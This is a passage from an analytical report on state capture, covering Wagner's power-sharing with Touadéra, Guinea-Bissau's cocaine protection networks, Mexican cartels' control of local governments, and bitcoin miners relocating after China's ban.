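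His record since then supports those nine. Rwandan troops help to guard him, which makes him less dependent on his Russian guards. He brought in Bancroft, put off Moscow's demands and obtained a constitution that lets him stay in office. *Two Wagner contacts dropped from Moscow delegation* (Africa Intelligence, 2026) reports that two pro-Russian figures were dropped at the last minute from his delegation to a summit in Moscow in October 2026, though it isn't clear that this was his decision.

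President Touadéra and the Russian mercenaries share power. The mercenaries were able to detain his guest, a Bancroft employee, in the capital, but Touadéra was able to get him released. Eledinov argues that neither side controls the system, because Touadéra would lose his protection by ending it and Moscow would lose a presence that pays for itself.

Touadéra and Wagner most likely captured the state together. He used Wagner to take power from rebels, rivals and parliament, and Wagner took the mines with his signed approval. Wagner controls much of the provincial army and its own mines, while Touadéra has kept the presidency and the right to choose other partners. It is unknown whether he could make Wagner leave. In 2025 and 2026 he was resisting Moscow's attempts to replace Wagner.

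## Is Guinea-Bissau a narco-state?

In the mid-2000s, journalists and UN officials began calling Guinea-Bissau, a former Portuguese colony between Senegal and Guinea, a "narco-state". Colombian traffickers were moving cocaine through the country with the help of some of its most senior politicians and military officers. Unlike Wagner, the traffickers had no great power behind them and no army to offer. They paid in money, so their case better shows what cash alone can buy from a weak government.

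West Africa is a detour for cocaine going from Latin America to Europe. *Cocaine markets in West Africa* (Bird, Madueke and Kane, 2026) explains that traffickers accept the longer journey because they can buy protection along it and lose fewer shipments. Some analysts think about 30 per cent of Europe's cocaine came through West Africa in 2025. Guinea-Bissau has a long coast with many informal landing places, and its Bijagós islands are especially hard to police. Much of what traffickers pay for is safe storage. Cocaine keeps well, so they can hold it in the country under guard and divide it into smaller loads before sending it north by truck or boat, or with air passengers.

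### An elite short of money

The war of independence, which ended in 1974, left Guinea-Bissau with almost no working administration. The politicians and former guerrillas who took over lived largely on money from abroad, and by the late 1990s that money was shrinking. They still had supporters to pay, so some of them sold weapons to separatists in southern Senegal. When the sales became public, President João Bernardo "Nino" Vieira dismissed the head of the army, although Vieira himself had been deeply involved. The army chief rebelled, and after a civil war in 1998 and 1999 Vieira fled to Portugal.

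Shaw reconstructed what happened next from more than 100 interviews with officers, politicians, police, journalists and others. He made two of his visits as a senior UN drugs official. He generally looked for several sources on each important point, but most of the interviewees are anonymous and some of their accounts conflict.

He found three groups behind the trade: Latin American suppliers, the politicians and officers who protected them, and a few intermediaries who knew both. The intermediaries were typically businessmen, and some had met traffickers while living in Spain or Portugal. Unlike the Colombians, they knew whom to pay in Bissau. They could also introduce officials to suppliers, and they have outlived most of the people they introduced.

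One of them reportedly put Vieira in touch with Colombians in neighbouring Guinea. Guinea's president was Lansana Conté, an old ally of Vieira's, whose household later helped BSGR get its Simandou permits. Vieira needed money for a political comeback. According to Shaw's sources, the cocaine trade also gave him the means to win over General Batista Tagme Na Waie, who had fought against him in the civil war. In October 2004 soldiers killed the head of the army in a revolt over pay, and Na Waie replaced him. Vieira won the presidential election in July 2005 after a well-funded campaign.

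### The whiteboard

Within months Latin Americans were arriving in Bissau, and officers were driving Hummers through the city. Late in 2005 a fisherman west of the capital found packages of white powder in the sea. He tried it as a seasoning and then as fertiliser. Three men flew in and tried to buy it back, accompanied by a military escort. The Judicial Police, the country's small detective force, arrested the men and seized €700,000, but they were free within days, apparently because the presidency intervened.

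In 2006 the same force seized 674 kilograms of cocaine, which went into a safe at the finance ministry. A treasury official said that soldiers then arrived and demanded to count it, and that nobody at the treasury saw it again. The government later claimed to have destroyed it.

The Judicial Police never had more than 15 officers and often lacked money for fuel. On 21 August 2007 they raided a warehouse in Bissau and arrested two Colombians. In the office they found a whiteboard with lines connecting the names of members of parliament, the head of the army, the president of the Supreme Court and presidential advisers, beside what looked like a rough record of payments. One corner showed four stick figures joined by arrows, drawn in red and partly rubbed out. Shaw, who has a photograph of the board, identifies them as Vieira, Na Waie, the defence minister Helder Proença and the interior minister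 Baciro Dabó.

The whiteboard is the best single piece of evidence about the network, because the traffickers apparently made it for their own use and had no reason to falsify it. But a name on it shows only that they thought the person mattered, not that the person took money.

The public prosecutor granted the two Colombians bail of €95,000, paid with cash that the police had seized during the arrest. The police refused to let them go until the prime minister intervened, and the Colombians left the country immediately.

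### Thefts and murders

The traffickers could get their men out of jail, but they couldn't trust the soldiers guarding their cocaine. *Cocaine politics in West Africa* (Bird, 2022) cites strong evidence that the military began stealing from its Latin American suppliers in 2007. *A murder and a shooting* (Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, 2025) dates the thefts to around 2006. The suppliers moved to neighbouring countries, and within about a year Bissau had lost most of its trade in large shipments.

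Protectors were tempted to steal because they earned only a fraction of each load. If the fee was 13 per cent of a shipment, as men negotiating for the military later asked, stealing one shipment brought in as much as protecting almost eight. An officer confident of keeping his post might still have preferred the fees, but few officers in Bissau could be that confident. Any group of soldiers could also keep a stolen load for itself, while everyone in the network lost the future business. The Colombians could at least leave, because they had no fixed assets such as a mine.

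Bird argues that the loss of income made the elite's quarrels worse. The four men in the corner of the whiteboard all died between March and June 2009. In January, soldiers assigned to the presidential palace had fired on Na Waie's car. He survived, but in March a bomb under the stairs of the military headquarters killed him, and soldiers loyal to him then beat and killed Vieira. In June soldiers shot Dabó at his home, a day before he was due to start campaigning for president. Proença also died in June, reportedly murdered on a road outside the capital.

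Nobody has established who ordered the killings. Some of Shaw's interviewees blamed Latin American traffickers for the bomb, which seemed too sophisticated for the army. They thought Vieira and Na Waie had been trying to take more control of the trade. Dabó and Proença may have been killed because they knew too much about Vieira's death, or because other officers wanted their share of the business. But Vieira and Na Waie were old enemies, and soldiers had killed the previous army chief before the cocaine boom. Drug money most likely raised the stakes in an existing fight.

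### When the protectors became traffickers

The civilians who governed after 2009 had little power over the army. Rear Admiral Bubo Na Tchuto, a former navy chief whom Shaw counts as the network's fifth member, had fled to the Gambia after a failed coup. In December 2009 he came back disguised as a fisherman and took refuge in the UN building in Bissau, where staff saw him spending hours on his mobile phone. On 1 April 2010 soldiers collected him, put the prime minister under house arrest and installed General António Indjai as head of the army. Crowds in the streets got the prime minister released, but Indjai kept his command and Na Tchuto stayed free.

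In April 2012 the army seized power outright, just before the second round of a presidential election. It cited the danger from 270 Angolan troops who were there to help reform the armed forces. The government had also listed 200 officers for retirement. Shaw concludes that control of the cocaine trade was at least one motive, and several observers reported more drug flights after the coup.

The events that followed fit Shaw's argument that protectors eventually try to take over the market they guard, because their fees give them the means and trading is more profitable. Officers in Bissau had at first left the deals to intermediaries. By 2013, two men who said they spoke for Indjai were in Colombia offering to buy cocaine. They also proposed that the military take its fee in cocaine, which the network would sell itself. The Colombians they were dealing with were informants for the US Drug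 Enforcement Administration, whose sting that year ended with Na Tchuto's arrest at sea. He later pleaded guilty in New York. American prosecutors also charged Indjai, who had stayed ashore, but the charge does not establish his guilt.

According to Shaw, the officers' attempt to become traffickers brought down the network. They knew how to protect a shipment at home but were amateurs at international deals. They had also pushed aside the civilians whose presence had made it hard to tell how far the state was involved.

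This explanation of why they were so exposed is persuasive, but Na Tchuto went to sea to collect a payment for letting cocaine through, which is what a protector does. The more serious mistake was probably dealing with foreigners directly. A general paid by a local businessman he has known for years never has to meet a buyer who might be an American agent.

Bird finds that trafficking fell after the arrests, partly because it moved to Guinea and Sierra Leone, but that officials kept selling protection to traffickers. When sanctions cut off foreign aid, the army's leaders gave officers unofficial logging concessions instead of pay, and timber exports to China reached 98,000 tonnes in 2014. A new civilian government dismissed the army chief, Antonio Indjai, in September 2014. The army lost its near-monopoly on protecting the cocaine trade, and civilians and intermediaries took larger roles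 in it.

### From the 2019 seizures to the junta

Police made hardly any large seizures for several years, and some observers concluded that the route had closed. Then in March 2019 the Judicial Police found 789 kilograms in the false bottom of a truck, and in September they seized another 1,869 kilograms. Bird and her co-authors note that large seizures in West Africa tend to cluster when traffickers lose protection, often during political upheaval, so a quiet period may mean that protection is working. The warning is sensible, but the claim is hard to test if both seizures and their absence count as signs of trafficking. Cocaine's retail price has fallen in many West African cities since 2019 and users say the drug is easier to find, which is better evidence that the regional trade is growing.

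In 2020 a court in Bissau convicted the businessman Braima Seidi Bá in absentia over the September shipment, along with Ricardo Ariza Monje, a Colombian-Mexican. The Supreme Court cleared both men in 2022, largely on procedural grounds, in a judgment that Bird and colleagues call highly contentious. The convictions of 13 other people stood. Investigators had also identified Bá as the tenant of the warehouse with the whiteboard, which links him to the building but doesn't show that he knew what was in it.

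Protectors and intermediaries have evidently kept stealing cocaine. In 2021 the Judicial Police investigated a kidnapping in which the kidnappers had tortured their victims over the theft of about 980 kilograms of the drug. A court gave two defendants suspended sentences and acquitted the other eight.

In September 2024 the authorities found 2.63 tonnes of cocaine on a private plane at Bissau's airport. That seizure is well documented, but the evidence for a theft in July 2025 comes from anonymous interviews. People close to the trade told GI-TOC that a local trafficker, helped by some soldiers, had stolen around 600 kilograms from Colombians, and that one of his men had shot a Colombian guard in the leg. The wholesale price in Bissau then reportedly fell from €10,000–16,000 a kilogram to €7,000 because the thief was selling in a hurry. At that price the load would still have earned him about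 €4.2 million. His need for quick cash may have been connected to the elections due that November.

Election campaigns in Guinea-Bissau are expensive. Bird puts their cost since 2005 at more than €30 million, in a country where the minimum wage is about €80 a month. Candidates have to pay for travelling rallies and give voters food, T-shirts and mobile phones. A trafficker who needs protection after the vote has good reason to fund several sides, and one prominent trafficker reportedly did so before the 2025 presidential election. Bird and her co-authors say there were indications of cocaine money in that election but call its involvement unproven.

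Guinea-Bissau voted on 23 November 2025, and both President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and his main opponent, Fernando Dias, claimed victory. The army seized power on 26 November, a day before the provisional results were due, according to allAfrica's *Report de deux ans de la présidentielle initialement prévue le 6 décembre* (2026). The army promised to restore civilian rule within a year. But on the anniversary of the coup, the junta's leader, General Horta Inta-a, moved the elections from 6 December 2026 to 26 November 2028. ABC News' *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026) reports that in his decree he blamed a lack of technical, material and financial means.

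Officers who expect to stay in power for two more years can offer traffickers longer protection, which affects incentives but is not evidence that anyone in the junta is selling it. Meanwhile, the regional cocaine trade has kept growing. In early May 2026, authorities intercepted a ship that had left Sierra Leone with more than 30 tonnes of cocaine, a record, according to allAfrica's *Une nouvelle enquête éclaire le rôle croissant de la région ouest-africaine* (2026).

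### Does the label fit?

Shaw rejects the term "narco-state" if it means that drug barons have subverted a state's institutions at many levels. Guinea-Bissau had police, customs officers and magistrates, but most of them barely functioned before the cocaine arrived, so traffickers had little to subvert. The money also went to a small group and its followers. Bird explains that cocaine traffickers need only a few powerful protectors because the drug is valuable, doesn't spoil and moves in bulk, whereas illegal loggers need villagers' cooperation and have to bribe community leaders. Most Bissau-Guineans get almost nothing from the trade and understandably dislike a label that seems to accuse them all.

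But the Judicial Police did function. This tiny force made arrests and seizures in 2005, 2006 and 2007, and each time more powerful people undid its work, which is subversion even if the institution was small. The argument for subversion has grown stronger since 2020, when a trial court convicted people over a shipment that detectives had seized the year before. Bird reports that after Embaló took office in 2020, the executive gained influence over prosecutors, the Supreme Court and the Judicial Police, who opened far fewer drug cases. So a country can come closer to being a narco-state in Shaw's sense as its institutions improve, because traffickers' allies have more to subvert.

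A looser definition seems more useful, in which a narco-state is one whose most powerful officials repeatedly sell state protection to traffickers and rely on the money to hold power. This fits Bird's description of a state that was weak at providing services but strong at protecting illegal markets. Guinea-Bissau met this definition under Vieira and probably again after the 2012 coup. The case for the years since 2020 is weaker, because much of the evidence about particular officials comes from unnamed sources.

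Even the looser version has a drawback, since "narco-state" suggests that traffickers run the government. In Guinea-Bissau, traffickers bought protection but never controlled the government. Colombian traffickers could get suspects released, but they couldn't stop the soldiers they paid from robbing them.

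## How do Mexican cartels control local and state governments?

Mexico is not a fragile state, but some of its towns have evidently been easy to capture. The national government collects taxes, holds elections and can send thousands of soldiers to any part of the country. Yet in some places drug cartels have picked mayors, commanded police forces and taken a cut of public budgets.

The political scientist Guillermo Trejo explains in Democracy Paradox's *Guillermo Trejo and Sandra Ley on the Political Logic of Criminal Wars* (2021) that Mexican cartels fight for particular towns to help them compete for trafficking routes, and have no ambition to rule the country. But a cartel that controls a town's police still has to worry about the state police, the army and federal prosecutors, who may answer to different political parties. Cartels therefore usually need protection from several levels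 of government, whereas in Guinea-Bissau a few generals could protect a shipment from almost everyone.

### How a cartel takes over a town

Mexican mayors have powers that are valuable to cartels. They collect property tax, appoint the heads of municipal agencies and pay for public works (Lee, 2026, *Organized Crime, Local Politicians, and State Capacity*). Mayors serve three-year terms and could not run for re-election until 2018. A cartel that bribes a mayor therefore soon has to start again with a new one, which gives it a reason to influence who wins elections.

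In the western state of Michoacán, criminal groups openly used the 2011 elections to take control of local governments. The dominant groups were La Familia Michoacana and the Knights Templar, which had just split from it. Trejo says they attacked candidates, killing some and frightening many others into withdrawing. They then demanded 10 to 20 per cent of municipal budgets from the winners, and took over the local police and the offices that handled property tax and business regulation. Tax records help extortionists because they list who owns what. The Knights Templar also took money from avocado and lime growers and from the iron ore trade.

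Mayors had little chance of refusing the cartels' demands. Ygnacio López Mendoza, mayor of the small town of Santa Ana Maya, complained publicly that criminals were charging mayors a fee, and was found dead in November 2013.

Mayors in these Michoacán towns paid the criminals, whereas traffickers in Bissau bribed officials. The Michoacán payments are closer to taxation than to corruption, which is why Trejo calls the arrangement criminal governance. The Knights Templar had gone beyond protection to control, in the terms used for Wagner's hold on the Central African army.

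Armed farmers in Michoacán rose against the Knights Templar in 2013, federal forces moved in the next year, and the group fell apart. Other groups continued the extortion. Bernardo Bravo, who led the lime growers around Apatzingán and had denounced what he called organised crime's "permanent commercial hijacking" of business, was killed in October 2025, according to Fortune's *El Botox, cartel leader of White Trojans, arrested in western Mexico* (2026). Michoacán is not unusual. In 2025 police raided an alleged extortion network in 14 municipalities of the State of Mexico, near the capital, and arrested a town councillor. Mexico News Daily's *Authorities bust extortion ring controlling farming, construction and even package delivery* (2025) links the network to La Familia Michoacana.

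### Iguala

Iguala, in the southern state of Guerrero, is the most notorious case of a captured town. On 26 September 2014, its police attacked buses that students from a rural teachers' college had commandeered. Six people died that night, and 43 students disappeared after police handed them to a gang called Guerreros Unidos.

Federal prosecutors said that Iguala's mayor, José Luis Abarca, had regularly given the gang two to three million pesos, of which at least 600,000 went towards controlling the police. His wife's brothers had worked for drug traffickers. If the prosecutors' figures are right, Iguala's taxpayers were funding the gang's control of their police. But the prosecutors' investigation relied partly on confessions obtained by torture, and the authorities later arrested the attorney general who had led it. A judge acquitted Abarca of kidnapping the students, but in 2023 another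 court sentenced him to 92 years in prison for other kidnappings.

Better evidence comes from the gang's messages, which American drug agents had intercepted. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that these showed gang members working with police commanders, local officials and soldiers across the area. More senior officials may also have protected the gang. Mexican authorities have since arrested a former governor accused of concealing evidence in the case, according to KJZZ's *Mexico arrests cartel figure accused of orchestrating mayor's killing* (2026).

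### Why the old pacts broke down

A single party, the PRI, held Mexico's presidency for seven decades until 2000 and governed every state for most of that time. Sandra Ley, Trejo's co-author, told Democracy Paradox that in the 1970s the party let its secret police and some army units profit from drugs while they hunted left-wing guerrillas. This kept dangerous men loyal and gave them control of the drug trade, and they regrouped the main traffickers into what became the Guadalajara cartel.

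By the late 1980s, state police were selling traffickers most of their protection. *Why Did Drug Cartels Go to War in Mexico?* (Trejo and Ley, 2017) argues that elections then broke up these arrangements. Cartels began fighting in the 1990s, when the federal government was not running a major campaign against them, and the fighting followed opposition victories in races for governor. *Fighting Turf Wars* (Trejo and Ley, 2020) uses interviews in six states to show how new governors dismissed senior and mid-level officials in the prosecutors' offices and state police, including those who had protected traffickers.

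The cartels could not tell whether the replacements would honour the old deals, so they hired their own gunmen, many of them policemen. Trejo says this happened first in Baja California, then in Chihuahua, Jalisco and Nuevo León. Each new militia gave the neighbouring cartel a reason to form one. The Gulf Cartel was the last of the five big cartels to form one. It recruited deserters from the army's special forces, who became the Zetas.

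A rival explanation is that Colombian traffickers were shifting their cocaine routes from the Caribbean to Mexico in the same years, which made Mexican territory more valuable. The state-by-state timing favours Trejo and Ley's account, but not decisively, because several of the states that elected opposition governors early lie on the US border, where territory was worth most. Their account also fits what Snyder and Durán Martínez predicted about protection rackets, which need officials who stay in their posts.

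Trejo and Ley blame the failure to reform the police rather than democracy itself. Opposition governors put their own loyalists in charge of unreformed police forces, so cartels could soon buy protection again, but from more sellers and with less certainty that any of them could provide it.

### Crackdowns and killings

In December 2006 President Felipe Calderón, of the conservative PAN, sent the army against the cartels. Killings rose sharply, but he had sent troops to places that were already violent, so it was hard to tell how much of the increase the crackdown caused.

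Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, used close elections to estimate the effect of electing a mayor from the PAN, whose mayors tended to support the president's campaign against drug trafficking. Towns that elected PAN mayors by a landslide probably differed from other towns in many ways, but the outcome of a very close race was largely chance. Dell therefore compared towns where PAN candidates narrowly won with towns where they narrowly lost, in elections held between 2007 and 2010, and confirmed that the two groups had been similar beforehand, including in their trends in violence.

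A narrow PAN victory led to 27 to 33 more drug-related killings per 100,000 residents each year throughout the mayor's term. Such killings rose to 5.5 times their earlier level where the PAN just won, and doubled where it just lost. More than 85 per cent of drug-related violence consisted of traffickers killing each other, and the increase was concentrated in places valuable for smuggling. Dell concludes that crackdowns weakened the group in control of a town, which encouraged its rivals to attack.

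Trafficking also moved, so a mayor who drove traffickers out could be sending them to neighbouring towns. Dell predicted which roads smugglers would use if they avoided towns where the PAN had narrowly won. When a town gained a predicted route, the value of drugs seized there rose by 18 per cent, and the chance of a drug-related killing in a given month rose from 4.8 to 6.2 per cent.

These groups also killed politicians. In *High-Profile Criminal Violence*, Trejo and Ley (2019) studied attacks on local officials and candidates between 2007 and 2012 to learn why cartels, which usually prefer quiet bribes, had turned to public murder. The need for money or protection only partly explained the attacks. They rose around local elections, when cartels could capture a new government from the start, and spread to adjoining municipalities, which suggests that cartels were trying to build larger territories.

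They also chose officials whom the federal government was unlikely to help, because those officials were easier to threaten. Ley says that the PAN's federal officials held daily coordination meetings with state governments run by their own party. In left-wing states such as Michoacán, they sent troops without consulting the state government and publicly accused it of corruption.

Ley also says that federal intervention contained violence in places the PAN governed, which is hard to reconcile with Dell's results. Dell looked at towns that either party could have won, while Trejo and Ley emphasised the contrast between PAN and left-wing governments, including at state level. A crackdown could have started fights in both PAN and left-wing states, with federal help limiting them in the PAN states. But the extra killings in Dell's PAN towns lasted for years, so federal help can't have achieved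 much there. Dell's design is also better for establishing cause.

Attacks on politicians have become more common since 2012. Data Cívica's *Democracia vulnerada* compares the 311 attacks that Trejo and Ley counted from 2006 to 2012 with about 836 from 2018 to 2023. The two counts may have used different methods, but the gap is large. ACLED's *Five key takeaways from the 2024 elections in Mexico* (2024) recorded 216 attacks on candidates, their relatives or their supporters. More than 80 per cent of these involved local posts.

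Lee estimates that attackers have killed at least 85 mayors since 2000. His study compares towns where an assassin killed the mayor with towns where the mayor escaped an attack unhurt, since both had been targets. Over the following six years, tax revenue was about 29 per cent lower where the mayor died. The share of public investment going to construction rose by 5.5 percentage points, while spending on basic operations fell by 40 per cent.

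Lee favors the explanation that a town government works badly after suddenly losing its mayor, though this also looks like capture, since construction contracts are an easy way to pay off a cartel. The effects shrink when the comparison towns have also lost their mayors for some other reason, and Lee found no change in the presence of criminal groups that would explain them. The study is therefore strong evidence that these murders damage local government, but fairly weak evidence that the killers then take it over.

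### Prosecutors, governors and a security minister

Cartels control higher-level officials mostly through bribes. Edgar Veytia, who oversaw prosecutions as attorney general of the Pacific state of Nayarit, took bribes from a trafficking group. In return, he freed its members after arrests and directed police against its competitors. American agents arrested him in 2017 while he was still in office. Two years later he pleaded guilty to drug conspiracy in New York and received a 20-year sentence.

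People often cite Tomás Yarrington, governor of Tamaulipas from 1999 to 2004, as a similar case, but his guilty plea does not prove that he took bribes from traffickers. American prosecutors accused him of taking money from the Gulf Cartel. When he pleaded guilty to money laundering in 2021, however, he admitted to taking more than $3.5 million in bribes from people and companies seeking business with his state, and to using the money to buy property in the United States.

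Genaro García Luna ran Mexico's federal investigative police and then, from 2006 to 2012, was President Calderón's security minister and the public face of the war on the cartels. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted him of helping the Sinaloa Cartel in return for bribes, and a judge later sentenced him to more than 38 years in prison. One former trafficker, Sergio Villarreal, testified that the monthly payments grew to as much as $1.5 million. Another, Jesús Zambada, said he handed over $5 million in cash at two restaurant meetings. In exchange, the cartel reportedly got safe passage for cocaine, warnings about investigations and information about its rivals.

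The case rested largely on testimony from traffickers who hoped for shorter sentences, and García Luna maintains his innocence. Even so, the jury's verdict is much stronger evidence than exists against most of the officials accused in Guinea-Bissau. It also complicates accounts of the crackdown, because it means one cartel was paying the minister who directed federal police against the cartels.

In the most important recent case, which is still unresolved, American prosecutors charged Rubén Rocha Moya, the governor of Sinaloa, and nine other current or former officials with drug trafficking on 29 April 2026. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Governor Of Sinaloa And Nine Other Current And Former Mexican Officials Charged* that the sons of the trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán helped Rocha win office in 2021 by kidnapping and intimidating his rivals.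 He allegedly promised them protection in return. A deputy state attorney general is accused of taking about $11,000 a month. A police commander in Culiacán, the state capital, allegedly took slightly more than $1,600 a month and lent the sons his officers for kidnappings and murders.

If these allegations are true, the sons controlled elections, prosecutors and police at the same time, for monthly payments far below the sums described at García Luna's trial. AP's *Mexican governor and mayor step down after U.S. drug trafficking indictments* (2026) reports that Rocha Moya temporarily stepped down in May. Two of the accused surrendered that month. One was Gerardo Mérida, Rocha Moya's former security minister, and the judge in his case described the evidence as "abundant" (Mexico News Daily, *NY judge sees 'abundant' evidence against Sinaloa's former top security official*).

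Mexico has not arrested the governor. *La FGR lanza nuevo señalamiento contra Estados Unidos por el caso Rocha* (Mendoza, 2026) reports that Mexican federal prosecutors said in July that the American evidence was insufficient. The governor belongs to President Claudia Sheinbaum's party, Morena, and *Un punto muerto entre EE.UU. y México* (ProPublica, 2026) calls him a close ally of hers. Her government may be shielding him, or it may doubt the evidence or object to foreign prosecutors choosing which Mexican politicians to remove. In late November he was still on leave and in Mexico (Aristegui Noticias, *Exdirector de la DEA pide enviar a Rocha Moya a EE.UU*, 2026).

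### The mayor of Uruapan and Operation Swarm

Carlos Manzo became mayor of Uruapan, the second-largest city in Michoacán, in 2024 after leaving Morena and running as an independent. He promised zero tolerance for organised crime and complained that the federal government was doing too little. On 1 November 2025, a gunman killed him in the main square while he was at a Day of the Dead celebration with his family (Reuters, *Mexico arrests alleged mastermind in popular mayor's killing*, 2025).

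Manzo had eight bodyguards, and police later arrested seven of them, according to Mexico News Daily's *7 of 8 bodyguards arrested in connection with Mayor Carlos Manzo's assassination*. By the end of July 2026, the authorities had detained 31 people over the murder, including a man they accuse of organising it. Manzo's widow, Grecia Quiroz, who succeeded him as mayor, welcomed that arrest but said much remained to be explained, according to Mexico News Daily's *Alleged mastermind of Uruapan Mayor Manzo's murder captured in Jalisco*. If any of the guards took part, the killers had captured the mayor's security detail even though they did not control him.

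Sheinbaum's government has also been arresting local officials it suspects of working with criminals. The campaign, Operation Enjambre ("swarm"), began in November 2024 with raids in the State of Mexico. Troops arrested the mayor of Amanalco, and the police chief of nearby Texcaltitlán shot himself as they closed in, according to ABC News' *A police chief in Mexico kills himself*. By May 2026, when police arrested the mayor of Atlatlahucan in Morelos, the operation had led to more than 140 arrests of officials, according to Mexico News Daily's *Morelos mayor and 5 other officials arrested in anti-corruption operation*.

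Brookings' *Mexican President Claudia Sheinbaum is cleaning house and consolidating power* gives a lower count of about 60 arrests, with 18 convictions by January 2026. That is a high share for Mexico, where prosecutors rarely succeed in more than 7 per cent of cases, even for serious crimes. Many of the detainees belong to Morena, Sheinbaum's own party, which makes the operation harder to dismiss as a purge of opponents. The arrests also show how local capture differs from capture in a fragile state, because a higher authority can still arrest the mayor. The next mayor may be no freer, however, since the gunmen who pressured the last one may still be in town.

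### Losing leaders and members

Removing cartel leaders has often increased competition for control of towns. Trejo argues that Calderón's strategy of killing or capturing them split the cartels into smaller groups, which could not all live off international trafficking. These groups turned to extortion and municipal money, so they needed influence over mayors.

Cartels also replace their losses. Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, a study published in *Science*, estimated that they had about 175,000 members in 2022, up from 115,000 in 2012. Nobody can count members directly, so the researchers worked backwards from deaths, disappearances and imprisonments. They modelled the growth of each of 150 cartels as

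dCᵢ/dt = ρCᵢ − ηCᵢ/C − θ Σⱼ SᵢⱼCᵢCⱼ − ωCᵢ²

Here Cᵢ is the size of one cartel and C is the combined size of all cartels. The first term is recruitment, and the others are losses from arrests, fighting with rivals (Sᵢⱼ measures how much two cartels clash) and people dropping out. The model implies that cartels need at least 350 recruits a week to avoid collapse.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that cartel members account for 10 per cent of the country's killings and disappearances and 5 per cent of its imprisonments. Moderate changes to these percentages gave a range of 160,000 to 185,000, but nobody knows the true shares, so the real uncertainty is probably wider. In a commentary in *Science*, Jonathan Caulkins, Beau Kilmer and Peter Reuter praised the attempt and examined the model's shortcomings, according to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland.

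Prieto-Curiel and colleagues project that killings would rise by 40 per cent by 2027 if nothing changed, rise by 8 per cent if arrests doubled, and fall by 25 per cent if recruitment halved. These projections don't show that arrests are ineffective, since doubling them would mean about 23 per cent fewer killings than if nothing changed. The model also fixes the total number of arrests regardless of how large the cartels become, so arrests matter less as cartels grow. *Why Locking Up Cartel Members Does not Work* (Prieto-Curiel, 2025) puts membership at about 183,000 in 2025.

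Two recent shocks offer a test outside the model. The Sinaloa Cartel has split into warring factions, and in February 2026 security forces killed Nemesio "El Mencho" Oseguera, the leader of the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. CFR, an American think tank, calls this one of the most significant disruptions to Mexican trafficking since the 1980s. But according to CTC Sentinel (2026), the effects on violence have differed from state to state, and it is too early to fully assess Sheinbaum's policy. It is also too early to say how many town halls have come under a different cartel's control. When a cartel splits, officials who sold it protection, such as police chiefs, have to choose a side.

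### Who controls whom?

Mexico's secret police organised traffickers before traffickers could dictate to mayors, and the Zetas learned their skills in the army, so criminals corrupting the state is only part of how the two became linked. Small Wars Journal's *El Centro Annotated Subject Bibliography* (2026) similarly describes a history in which the state co-opted criminals before criminals co-opted parts of the state. Trejo and Ley describe a "gray zone" where officials and criminals depend on each other, and some parts of the state fight traffickers while others work for them.

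The claim that officials control criminals as often as criminals control officials can't be tested properly, because nobody has counted how often each happens. The cases suggest that control depends on which side can more easily replace the other. A cartel in Michoacán could kill a mayor and wait for the next one, while the mayor had only a small police force that the cartel might already control. García Luna, as federal security minister, could decide which cartel to raid, and several were willing to pay for his favour. Being able to choose among them put him in a much stronger position than a mayor, though it didn't put him in charge of the cartels.

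State governments fall in between. Veytia could free a trafficker or send police after one, so he had something to bargain with. If the charges against Rocha Moya are true, he owed his election partly to the people he was protecting, and they could presumably have backed another candidate in the next election.

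## What happened to crypto miners and scam compounds that moved to lenient places?

Bitcoin miners and online scammers have much more choice about where to operate than Mexican cartels, which have to fight for particular towns because smuggling routes run through them. A bitcoin mine is a building full of computers that compete to verify transactions and earn new bitcoins, and it can run anywhere with plenty of electricity and an internet connection. A scam compound is a guarded site where workers, many of them captives, defraud strangers online. It also needs an internet connection, but far less power. Both could choose a country largely by how its officials behaved, which makes them the closest precedents for anyone seeking a safe place for computers.

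### After China's ban

China once hosted most of the world's bitcoin mining. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that China's share of the network's computing power had already fallen from about 75 per cent in September 2019 to 46 per cent in April 2021. Chinese provinces began closing mines that spring, and a national ban followed.

The first three columns below come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, where Rauchs worked. The last is an industry estimate from Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026), so small differences between it and the others mean little.

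| Share of world bitcoin mining, % | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.8 | 35.4 | 37.8 | 36.7 |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2 | 18.1 | 13.2 | not in top ten |
| Russia | 6.8 | 11 | 4.7 | 17.2 |
| China | 46 | 0 | 21.1 | 12.2 |

The United States gained the most mining after China's ban, which suggests that many miners were looking for reliable contracts rather than officials they could influence. China's share recovered to a fifth of the world's mining within months, but miners probably did not rebuild that much capacity so quickly. Many had probably never left, since the Cambridge estimates were based on internet addresses, which miners can disguise.

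Miners follow cheap power because electricity makes up most of their cash costs. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, a survey of mostly North American firms, found that the median miner spent $55.50 in cash for every megawatt-hour it used, including $45 on electricity. A price rise of one cent per kilowatt-hour would increase that miner's cash costs by 18 per cent, so a government can drive miners out by raising the price of power, without banning them.

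### Kazakhstan's welcome runs out

Kazakhstan was attractive to crypto miners because it borders China and capped its electricity prices. Miners could bring in machines within weeks, whereas a power station takes years to build. Digital Money Box's *Kazakhstan Cracks Down on Illegal Mining, Busts 13 Crypto Farms* describes how the government first welcomed them, then blamed them for a growing power shortage and had to import more electricity from Russia. During winter blackouts, the government shut down even the legal mines. Registration probably did little to protect these mines, since it gave the authorities their locations.

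In February 2022, a month after protests over fuel prices turned deadly, Kazakhstan's President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev ordered officials to check every crypto mine's tax and customs papers. Over three days that month, they stopped illegal sites with a combined capacity of 202 megawatts, according to *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*, published by the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan. Another 106 mines had closed by mid-March, 51 of them by force. The seized machines were worth about $194 million, according to The Block's *Kazakhstan has confiscated nearly $200 million in mining equipment from unregistered miners*.

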